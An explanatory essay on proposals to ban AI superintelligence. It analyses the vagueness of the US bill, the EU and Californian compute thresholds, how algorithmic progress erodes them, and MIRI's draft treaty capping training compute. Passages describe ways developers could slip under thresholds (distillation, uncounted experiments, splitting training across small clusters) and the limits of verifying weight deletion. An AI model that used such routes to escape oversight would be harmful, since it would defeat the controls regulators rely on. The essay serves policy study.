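The United States Constitution forbids the government to take away a person's liberty without due process of law. Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, which rests on that guarantee, judges can strike down a criminal statute if ordinary people cannot tell what it prohibits, or if it gives police and prosecutors so little guidance that they can choose whom to punish. *McBoyle* and *Harriss*, which required fair notice, follow similar reasoning. The Supreme Court does not demand mathematical precision, however, and it accepted in *Petrillo*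 that a valid law may have marginal cases.

The bill's test of human performance can be compared to the wage law in *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926). Oklahoma had made it a crime for certain contractors to pay less than the "current rate" of wages in "the locality". The Supreme Court struck the law down because workers in the same trade earned different amounts and nobody could say how far a locality extended. The bill's phrases "human cognitive performance" and "most domains" have the same two faults, because people's performance varies widely and nobody has fixed a list of domains.

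*Johnson v. United States* (2015) bears more on the disempowerment test. A federal statute lengthened sentences for people whose earlier crimes involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury". To apply it, judges had to imagine the ordinary version of a crime, estimate its risk, and decide whether that risk was large enough. The Court held that this left too much to guesswork. It added that it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws under which a jury applies a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did.

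A prosecutor would argue that the AI bill is on the safe side of that distinction, because the jury would have a real model to assess. The defence would answer that the jury must still imagine a takeover that has not happened, with an unspecified number of copies of the model facing unspecified opponents, and decide whether it would succeed. The defence seems to have the stronger argument. *Petrillo* would not help the government much either, because the doubtful cases under this bill could include the main products of several of the country's largest companies.

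### What recklessness and agency rules would add

American criminal law usually treats people as reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court observed that requiring proof of the defendant's state of mind can make a law less vague, especially when the complaint is that the law doesn't give fair notice. It made a similar point in *McFadden v. United States* (2015), about drugs with a chemical structure "substantially similar" to that of a banned one. But the government had to prove knowledge in that case, which is harder than proving recklessness.

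The recklessness standard in the American bill would protect a developer whose model turned out far stronger than anyone had reason to expect. It would also make some prosecutions easier, because AI companies write down what they expect their models to do. For example, a manager who ran the same kind of test with the same safeguards after the Hugging Face breach could hardly claim to be unaware of the danger.

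But a recklessness standard doesn't settle what counts as superintelligence. An engineer may know every score a model has achieved and still not know whether the law compares it with average adults or with leading experts. The standard also leaves open how large a risk has to be. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone may think a 1% chance of building it is plainly substantial, but a jury might disagree.

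The standard also gives companies an incentive to avoid testing, because an executive who commissions thorough tests and discusses the results frankly in emails creates more evidence of awareness than a rival who doesn't look. Congress could reduce that incentive by making the tests compulsory, so that failing to run them would be a separate and much clearer offence.

Agency rules could fix more of the defect. In *Hoffman Estates* the Court also gave weight to a business's ability to ask officials to clarify the law. In *Touby v. United States* (1991) it let Congress authorise the attorney general to add drugs temporarily to the list of controlled substances, even though making or selling them then became a crime. The Department of Artificial Intelligence might publish a set of tasks, a human comparison group and a pass mark, and treat any system above the mark as superintelligence. Since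 *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so Congress would be wise to expressly authorise the department to define the term.

Once officials had done this, the published test would be the real trigger, and the statute's wording would mainly limit what the test could contain. The department would not exist when the bill took effect, so at first there would be no published test. During that period, the pause would cover anyone training above 10^25 operations, and those developers would at least know which rule applied to them. A developer below the threshold would have only the statute's definition to go by and would risk a 20-year sentence for violating it.

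Courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulation with civil penalties than in criminal law. A drafter could therefore use the broad definition to guide officials who decide whether to grant a charter, and reserve prison for people who build an advanced system without one. Developers would know whether they held a charter, even if they could not tell whether their next model would be superintelligent.

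British judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament for vagueness, but they expect criminal law to be clear. Lord Bingham, who read the embryo statute generously in *Quintavalle*, held in *R v Rimmington* (2005) that people must be able to know what is forbidden before they do it. Under the Human Rights Act, judges could interpret Sobel's definition narrowly or declare it incompatible with the right to clear criminal law. A declaration would leave the law in force until Parliament changed it.

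### Objections and prospects

Much of the political opposition has little to do with the definition. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill partly addresses this objection by making such agreements a goal of American foreign policy and calling for export controls, but the pause would start before any agreement was signed. Roll Call also quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, as preferring "a more measured approach", although he praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously.

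Some people in the industry support the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* names two who work at leading developers, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI and Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind. Scholz, speaking for himself, called existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path.

The same article, published before the November elections, described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats then won both chambers, and that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, has called for a pause, regulation and a permanent ban. Sanders and Casar had wanted the bill to be a top priority if Democrats won. But Landes warns against reading the results as a mandate for the bill, because the voters who passed about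 33 restrictive local measures on data centres were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

President Trump remains the largest obstacle. He told the United Nations in September that "We will only encourage superintelligence", and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto. He has also ordered his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". A statute can define its own terms, but if officials follow that order, federal documents will use the name of the technology the bills would ban for ordinary AI such as spam filters and satnavs.

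The Senate bill, S. 5493, and its House companion, H.R. 10538, were still in committee after the elections. If Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, they will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Sanders and Casar could then revise the definition a second time, starting by specifying which humans a system has to exceed.

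## The European and Californian compute thresholds

The American bill's pause would start at 10^25 operations, a threshold already in the EU's AI Act. Under the EU law, a company that passes it may keep training but must notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks and protect it from theft. California's law has a similar threshold at 10^26. Both laws impose duties on developers, but neither limits how large a model anyone may train. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine practices that the Act bans, including social scoring and "nudification" apps, but training a large model is not one of them.

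### Counting the operations

For each token of training text, the software first runs the model forward to get a prediction. This takes about two operations per parameter (weight), one multiplication and one addition. The software then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The formula suits a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token.

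Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the European threshold. Austria's regulator reached the same figure, according to *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German trade article.

An inspector can also estimate compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Meta reported about 30.8 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which peak at about 989 trillion operations a second, and it achieved roughly 40% of that speed. The result is 4.4 × 10^25 operations, about 16% above the other estimate. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method, with an error margin of 30%.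 A company that estimates 8 × 10^24 may therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25 and crossed the 10^25 threshold without knowing it.

The formula needs more care with models that use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 if P is 37 billion and 6.0 × 10^25 if P is 671 billion. The first figure is correct because the remaining parameters aren't used in the computation for that token. But a carelessly drafted statute that multiplied total parameters by training tokens would wrongly place DeepSeek-V3 above the European threshold of 10^25.

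Lawmakers also have to decide which compute to count toward a model's total. Published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, but the Commission, as a general rule, wants companies to count all the compute that contributes to a model's abilities.

| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Testing the finished model |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that anyone can download |
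| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Training a larger model that this one learns to imitate |
| | Training the separate models that score answers during post-training |
| | Experiments that only teach the staff something |

Most of these choices are individually defensible, since nobody could say how much of a laboratory's past research belongs to its latest model, but together they leave a lot of compute uncounted. A company could use 10^26 operations on experiments, discover a better method, and then apply it in a training run of 9 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold.

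### What follows from crossing 10^25 in Europe

Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", defined as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The law then classes it as a model with systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its hardware secure. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that breach these duties up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

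Under Article 52, a provider has two weeks to notify the European Commission once its model meets the threshold, or once it knows that the model will. The Commission expects companies to estimate the total compute before the main pre-training run begins, so Europe gets a warning before the model exists. A company that starts below the threshold must keep counting compute through later training.

A provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model is not among the most advanced, using actual or forecast benchmark results. It carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while officials consider the case. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because the Commission treats them as a way to manage the risk, not as evidence that there is none. Officials can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. Officials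 can therefore correct the threshold's errors in both directions, but this requires the kind of judgment about ability that the threshold was meant to avoid.

A separate, much lower threshold of 10^23 operations helps establish whether a model is general-purpose. Here too the Commission adds a judgment about what the model can do. A model trained with 10^24 operations only to play chess or predict the weather falls outside the rules because it cannot do a wide range of tasks. A ban that aims to spare narrow systems could usefully copy this exception.

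Under a separate Commission rule, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* presents this as a high threshold that excludes most fine-tuning. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. A company could use 10^25 operations to improve Llama, enough to bring a new model under the systemic-risk rules, without normally becoming the modified model's provider. The one-third figure is only indicative, and in 2025 the Commission expected few modifications to reach it. But post-training has become a much larger part of AI development, and the rule gives the most latitude to companies that start from the largest open models.

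Internal use is the more serious gap for a ban on superintelligence. The AI Act imposes duties on companies that put a model on the European market, and it excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market. The Commission does treat a model as marketed if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product or service. But a company that kept a model in its own laboratory to do AI research, and sold nothing that depended on it, would probably have no duties under the Act.

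### California's line at 10^26

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a foundation model (a general model that others can adapt to many tasks) with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, including publishing a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

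The 10^26 threshold predates the Act. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, trace it to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and to SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The version of SB 1047 that passed also required a model to have cost more than $100 million to train. SB 53 uses a revenue test instead, so a well-funded start-up with little revenue can train above 10^26 and escape the main duties. That makes sense if the aim is to spare small businesses from paperwork, but a ban would have to cover such start-ups too.

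California counts the compute used for the original training run and for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to the model. A company that lightly modifies another developer's 10^26-operation model therefore arguably becomes a frontier developer itself. In Europe, its status would depend on how much compute the modification used, so the two laws could treat different companies as the developer of the same model.

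### The case for compute

Pistillo and colleagues (*The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, 2025) give several reasons for regulating by compute. Developers cannot train a model without compute, and using more of it generally produces a more capable model. Officials can estimate the amount before training and check it afterwards. Compute is also expensive, so a threshold can exempt universities and small companies.

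Compute thresholds do well on the tests of administrability because an outsider can check a company's declaration against purchase records, electricity use and cloud provider logs. Checking is easier because a handful of factories make nearly all high-end AI chips, and *The Closing Window* notes that relatively few large data centres hold most of the computing power. A frontier developer would find it hard to hide tens of thousands of chips, although it could divide the work among several sites.

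The cost of training is becoming less effective at keeping small developers below the thresholds. If an H100 runs at half its peak speed, as the Commission assumes in one of its worked examples, a run of 10^25 operations takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, which would cost about $11 million at $2 an hour. That is a lot for a university department but not for a moderately successful start-up. A run of 10^26 operations would cost ten times as much.

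Even these supporters did not claim that compute measures danger. Pistillo and colleagues wrote that a threshold should be "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", with some way of updating it. A filter can be fairly crude if it leads to an evaluation, since a company with a harmless model loses some time and money, but an error is much more serious if it can send someone to prison.

### Strong models with modest training runs

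Epoch AI's count, last updated in 2025, lists 33 publicly disclosed models that probably used at least 10^25 operations, the European threshold. Epoch inferred some of the totals from benchmark scores because the developers published too little information. A criminal ban using that threshold would have covered at least these 33 models, although none was superintelligent and most were ordinary commercial products.

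The European threshold also misses some strong models. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, and described it as comparable to OpenAI's o1. By the calculation above, training V3 took about a third of the threshold compute, and the later training for R1 added comparatively little. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, o1 was far ahead of GPT-4, which had taken about 2 × 10^25 floating-point operations to train. If DeepSeek's comparison was even roughly right, R1 surpassed GPT-4 less than two years after GPT-4's release, despite falling below the threshold that GPT-4 exceeded.

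OpenAI's models show that this can also happen at a company that isn't short of chips. OpenAI doesn't publish its training compute, but Epoch inferred in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Yet GPT-5 set a new record on the index, which GPT-4.5 never did. A compute threshold between the two would have banned the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Epoch attributed the reversal to a shift towards post-training, which at the time gave OpenAI more improvement for its money than a larger pre-training run. Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more compute again, so the reversal may have been temporary, but a ban would still have to work during such periods.

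Reinforcement learning is post-training that rewards a model for correct answers, and most of its compute goes into generating those answers. The formula C ≈ 6PD estimates this compute poorly, because a model may produce many long attempts for each adjustment to its weights. The Commission's general rule should still count it, since it contributes to the model's abilities, and California's law mentions reinforcement learning by name. Post-training does weaken the early warning, because a company can finish pre-training at 6 × 10^24 operations and decide months later, perhaps in several stages, how much more to add.

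Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer trains a small model to imitate the answers of a large one, its teacher, and the small model acquires part of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. The Commission does not count the compute used to train the teacher. Including it would be odd, since one teacher can be used to train hundreds of small models and its compute would be counted again for each. But the exclusion makes a small compute total a poor guide to the ability of a model with a strong teacher. A ban could address this by forbidding the teacher, if nobody had already built it.

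Using more compute when a model runs can also substitute for training, for example when the model makes many attempts and keeps the best. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, estimated that for several techniques a developer could cut training compute about tenfold by using ten to a hundred times more compute each time the model runs. With that extra compute, a model that took 10^24 operations to train could perform like one that took 10^25. Neither the European nor the Californian total includes compute used to run the model. Including it would not help much because, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out, a popular chatbot can use more compute answering simple questions than its developer used to train it. An inspector would have to look at how much compute goes into a single task, which can't be measured before someone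 sets the task.

### How a fixed threshold ages

Better methods also reduce the compute that a given level of ability requires. Suppose they reduce it by a factor of g each year. A run of 10^25 operations in t years' time will then match a run of

10^25 × g^t

with today's methods. To keep the same ability on the forbidden side of the line, officials would have to lower the threshold to 10^25 / g^t.

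*The Closing Window* cites estimates of g from 3 to 60. The lowest comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), which found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. In 2025, Ho and another group estimated about 6 in the paper that set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The two highest estimates are from Aaron Scher, a co-author of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. In a 2025 LessWrong post, he measured how quickly the least compute used to reach each level of ability fell among models from 2023 to 2025. The median across levels was 16, and an average using weights he chose was 60.

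The table projects each estimate three years ahead. The last column converts the lowered threshold into hours on a single H100 at half its peak speed. The original threshold of 10^25 operations would take 5.6 million hours.

| Yearly gain (g) | Estimate | What a 10^25 run in three years would match today | Threshold that holds ability constant | H100 hours at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
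| 3 | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 208,000 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 2.2 × 10^27 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 26,000 |
| 16 | Scher, median | 4.1 × 10^28 | 2.4 × 10^21 | 1,400 |
| 60 | Scher, weighted average | 2.2 × 10^30 | 4.6 × 10^19 | 26 |

Even at the slowest rate, officials would have to halve the threshold every seven or eight months. At 60-fold a year, they would have to halve it every two months, and after three years a single chip could complete the banned training run in just over a day. *The Closing Window* accepts that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

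The bottom row is not a forecast. Scher called his analysis quick and warned that it might contain major mistakes, and his own guess for the following year was closer to 20, with a very wide range. Three years of gains at 60 would also require the recent pace to continue in models far smaller than those he studied. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the past gain depended on scale, so small models had benefited much less than large ones. A rate measured on runs of 10^24 may therefore not apply at 10^20.

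The estimates also differ because they measure different kinds of progress. Scher measured catch-up, the fall in the compute needed to reach an ability that some model already has. Developers who are catching up know that the level is attainable, can read about some of the methods, and can train on the answers of the model they are chasing. The leading developer has no stronger model to learn from. Frontier progress, meaning how much further the leader gets from the same compute through better methods, is therefore likely to be slower. It is also harder to measure, because the leader usually increases its compute at the same time.

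As long as nobody has built superintelligence, a ban's safety margin shrinks at the frontier rate, which determines how quickly the first such system comes within reach of a permitted run. If somebody does build one, the catch-up rate determines how soon others can do the same with less compute. A regulator who used the catch-up rate of 60 before then would probably set the threshold much too low, and one who used the frontier rate of 3 afterwards might be disastrously slow. The catch-up rate already matters for precursors that some models have, such as skill at hacking.

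### Pressure to raise the European number

In Europe, the argument is mostly about raising the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on their companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, who wants superintelligence prohibited, also supported a revision.

The AI Act is concerned with the most advanced models of the day, which the European Commission does not regard as a fixed level of ability. The compute behind frontier models grew by a factor of four to five a year between 2010 and May 2024, according to figures cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. If that continued for three years, a threshold that tracked the most advanced models would have to rise by a factor of 64 to 125. To track a fixed level of ability instead, the threshold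 would have to fall by a factor of at least 27 over the same period.

The number of models above a fixed threshold keeps growing. Epoch AI warned that regulators would have to either handle many qualifying models or raise the threshold over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. It also tests a relative threshold, set at a tenth of the largest training run so far, which would capture a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year. An office that reads safety reports could manage that many, but a relative threshold would be perverse as a ban, because each larger run would raise the limit and bring earlier runs closer to being legal.

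The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, without a new law. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months. The amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that they did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to the threshold among the amendments. In California, a state department must recommend updates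 to the definitions every year from 2027, but it cannot make them itself.

The officials with the most experience of a compute threshold have spent more than a year considering a single revision, which would raise the number, as companies want. Lowering it would be harder, because each cut would make somebody's lawful business illegal. The ban would soon cover ordinary small models. The Commission's worked examples include a language model with one billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone, that took 6.5 × 10^23 operations to train. If the ban's threshold started at 10^25 and fell at the slowest rate in the table, it would cover a training run of that size within three years.

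## A draft treaty that would cap training compute

In November 2025, Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft agreement that would go further than the European and Californian laws. It would forbid training above a limit set at a tenth of Europe's threshold. The United States and China would sign first, and other countries would join later. In a conference version published in July 2026, Scher and colleagues present the draft as what the prohibition in the *Statement on Superintelligence* could look like in practice. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the same limits as the first version.

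### A presumption instead of proof

The agreement forbids members from developing superintelligence "by any means". Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". On its own, this definition would be no easier to apply than the disempowerment test in the American bill.

The draft treaty presumes a developer's intent instead of requiring proof of it. If a developer breaks the training limits without authorisation from the treaty's technical body, its work "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". An inspector has to establish only how much compute the developer used and whether it had permission. Proof that the developer was building something else, such as a customer-service chatbot, would make no difference.

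Developers can rebut the presumption in the EU's AI Act, but the draft treaty has no provision for rebutting its own, so a developer has to make its case before training. The technical body can exempt self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work it considers safe, even above the cap.

An American prosecutor could not use this presumption to convict anyone, because due process requires the state to prove every element of a crime, including the defendant's aim if the statute specifies one. Congress could avoid this problem by making the unauthorised training run itself the offence. The presumption would matter more between governments. According to MIRI, members could respond to credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence with sanctions and, in an emergency or after other methods had failed, with cyber or military attacks on the facilities. Iran could enrich uranium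 to 60% and still deny that it wanted a bomb, but a government that secretly trained a model above the cap could not use the same defence.

### The limits and the chips

The agreement sets three limits on compute. They apply to any process that adjusts a model's weights, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

| Compute used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training up to 10^22 operations | No report or permission needed |
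| Training from 10^22 to 10^24 | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Training above 10^24 | Forbidden without an exemption |
| Post-training above 10^23 | Forbidden |

In the middle band, a developer would hand over its training code and a compute estimate, and give the technical body supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

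The separate limit on post-training is mainly for models that existed before the agreement. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025, many with weights that anyone can download. Governments cannot take back downloaded copies, but they may be able to stop people from improving them substantially. The agreement therefore treats all further training of an older model as post-training. It also counts either the raw operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so that developers cannot lower their total by using less precise numbers.

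Inspectors can enforce these limits only if they know where the chips are. Within 120 days, governments would have to move every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared and monitored sites. Large data centres could stay where they were, under the same owners. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because a cluster of that size, running efficiently, would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. A hobbyist would be unlikely to own that many chips, and training a forbidden model on an undeclared cluster of that size would take a long time.

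The cluster limit restricts post-training much less. The same 16 chips would reach the 10^23 limit in about ten weeks, so a small group could illegally upgrade a downloaded model without owning enough hardware to have to declare it. Scher and colleagues accept that the cluster limit might have to fall to eight chips, which would double the time. But they think intelligence agencies can probably locate a data centre with 10,000 of these chips, may or may not find one with 1,000, and would struggle to find one with fewer than 100.

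### Why the cap needs limits on research

Better methods would shorten those times. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, the slowest estimate in the previous section, after three years 16 chips could do in 27 days what now takes them two years. Even if inspectors perfectly enforced the unchanged cap of 10^24 at every declared site, somebody could train an equally capable model in an office.

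Scher and colleagues worry about sudden improvements as well as this steady erosion. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years' progress at once. A different approach to AI might need few specialised chips. The agreement therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across scattered computers, and more advanced AI chips.

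A cap on compute alone would still allow much of this research. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop 36 methods found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half could have been developed under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations, 1/250 of the MIRI agreement's reporting threshold.

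Barnett, who also co-wrote the agreement, counted only experiments in the papers that introduced each method. His count leaves out failed attempts, later tests at larger scale and work that companies kept private, so the research used more compute than he counted. But researchers with less compute would probably have found ways to use it more sparingly.

A cap might still slow efficiency gains more than this suggests, because small training runs have benefited from them much less than large ones. An earlier study estimated a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, but Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold at small scale. Small runs gained less mainly because the transformer saves more compute as the run gets larger. The team's experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so the figures for large models are extrapolations.

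*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes two models with different implications for a cap. The usual model is C = A × T, where C is capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute. Better algorithms then help at any scale of compute, so capability can keep rising even if T is fixed. In an extreme alternative, the formula holds only while T is greater than A. Once A reaches T, capability stays at T² however much the algorithms improve, so a cap on compute would be enough to limit capability.

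But the same paper suggests another explanation for the pattern, which is that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. Under a cap, they would have a strong reason to look for methods that suit small runs, a shift that Barnett also considers plausible. A government that relied on compute limits alone would be assuming that researchers would not find any.

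### A second line, around research

The restriction on research brings back the problem that the compute cap was meant to avoid. A training method is forbidden or controlled if it would "significantly increase" ability towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the compute required. Research on a particular application remains unrestricted if it does not advance general ability. Suppose a hospital team finds a way to train a scan-reading model with half the usual compute, and the method works just as well on language. Although the team's purpose was permitted, its method may be restricted, and the team would find this out only by trying it on a language model. American officials face the same difficulty with pathogen experiments.

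Putting a number on "dramatically" would only partly help, because the size of an efficiency gain depends on where it is measured. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the older design at one level of performance and 29 times less at a more demanding one, so a legal limit on efficiency gains would have to specify the level. Most of the smaller improvements they tested gave less than a twofold gain, so researchers could also make substantial progress through a series of steps too small to call dramatic.

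The approved list of methods is easier to apply because an inspector can compare a developer's code with it, without forecasting what a new method might lead to. But the list binds only training runs above 10^22 operations, and the transformer experiments were far below that. For smaller projects, the agreement relies on interviews with researchers, monitoring of their employment, auditors inside some organisations and protection for whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, and perhaps a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. However, around 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics.

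Members would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Scher and colleagues point to American nuclear law, under which some information about weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. Courts have not settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that wanted to print an account of how the hydrogen bomb works. Restricting AI research would also be more disruptive than restricting nuclear secrets, because few people outside government needed to know how to build a hydrogen bomb. Universities teach students how to train neural networks more efficiently, and companies that train models want to hire those students.

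The authors admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and say they are not excited about it. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) agrees that hardware controls alone would not stop progress, but notes that governments rarely try to monitor or shape algorithmic research, largely because of political and practical obstacles.

### The price of a wide margin

The cap is lower than the compute used to train models that companies already offer. DeepSeek-V3 took about three times the permitted compute, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times, and GPT-4, released in 2023, about twenty times. At the chip prices used in the previous section, a training run at the cap would cost about $1.1 million, so the prohibition would reach well beyond the handful of companies that say they want to build superintelligence.

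Companies could keep running the models they had when the agreement took effect. They could sell GPT-6 Astra for decades but could not train a replacement for it, or even a much weaker model from scratch if that took more than 10^24 operations. The agreement therefore separates existing models from new ones, largely regardless of their ability.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit models' abilities directly, but they argue that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before its developer trains it. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take either, so they prefer to set the limit too low than too high. They also want a buffer against better methods, including those that researchers discover before the agreement takes effect. And they want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model, because once one exists, inspectors would have to control every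 computer able to run it.

How long such a buffer lasts depends on the research restrictions. If a dangerous model would take M times more compute than the cap allows today, and methods improve by a factor of g each year, the margin runs out after

ln(M) / ln(g) years.

A hundredfold margin lasts about four years if g is 3, and just over one year if g is 60. No one knows M, so no one knows how much safety the 10^24 limit provides. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls the numbers "best-guess numbers". The technical body could test models from the middle band and propose a new cap, and its director could tighten the limits immediately for thirty days. After that, either the United States or China could veto the change.

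A rule like this would ban new general-purpose models, including ordinary commercial ones. That is the obvious objection to it, and MIRI does not really dispute the point. It lists forgone benefits, losses to industry and financial markets, and the end of America's technological lead among the drawbacks. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that too low a threshold would leave "a huge amount of value on the table". MIRI accepts these drawbacks because of the 10% chance of extinction, but the cap would be justified only if it greatly reduced that risk.

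The draft is therefore hard to reconcile with the campaigners' claim that governments can ban superintelligence and leave useful AI alone. Customers would keep the AI systems they already have, and narrow systems could still improve. But the treaty would ban the next general model even if it were nowhere near superintelligence.

### How governments could lose the option

There is a case for acting early even if governments do not adopt the cap now. Barnett's *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, examines what would prevent governments from imposing such a regime later if they wanted to. He describes fifteen developments in four groups and judges how easily governments could reverse each.

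| Group | Example | Rated almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking hardware | Smuggled chips end up in unknown places | 0 of 3 |
| Keeping the cap effective | Developers train across many small clusters | 2 of 4 |
| Dangerous models | Somebody releases the weights | 3 of 3 |
| Politics | The economy comes to depend on AI progress | 0 of 5 |

The two developments in the second row are continued progress in algorithms and new approaches, including models that gain ability by running for longer. Once researchers know a better method, nobody can take that knowledge away. Several developments would also make others worse. For example, untracked chips do little harm while frontier training requires one enormous data centre, but they become a serious problem once developers can link small clusters over the internet.

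The third row depends on the difference between training a model and running it. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Ordinary training also leaves copies on many machines, and *The Closing Window* describes verifiable deletion as an unsolved problem. A government that discovered a dangerous model after training could order the developer to erase it, but could not prove to a rival that no copy survived.

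Barnett assumes that today's models are not catastrophically dangerous, so governments could let people keep running them. But he counts as catastrophically dangerous even a model that could substantially help to develop a directly harmful one, or that someone could modify to do so. Companies already use their models to write code and run experiments, so this assumption may be the first to fail. If it does, a cap on training would no longer be enough, and inspectors would have to monitor what the models were doing. The plan also assumes that frontier training will still need large clusters and that the United States and China can get most other countries to join.

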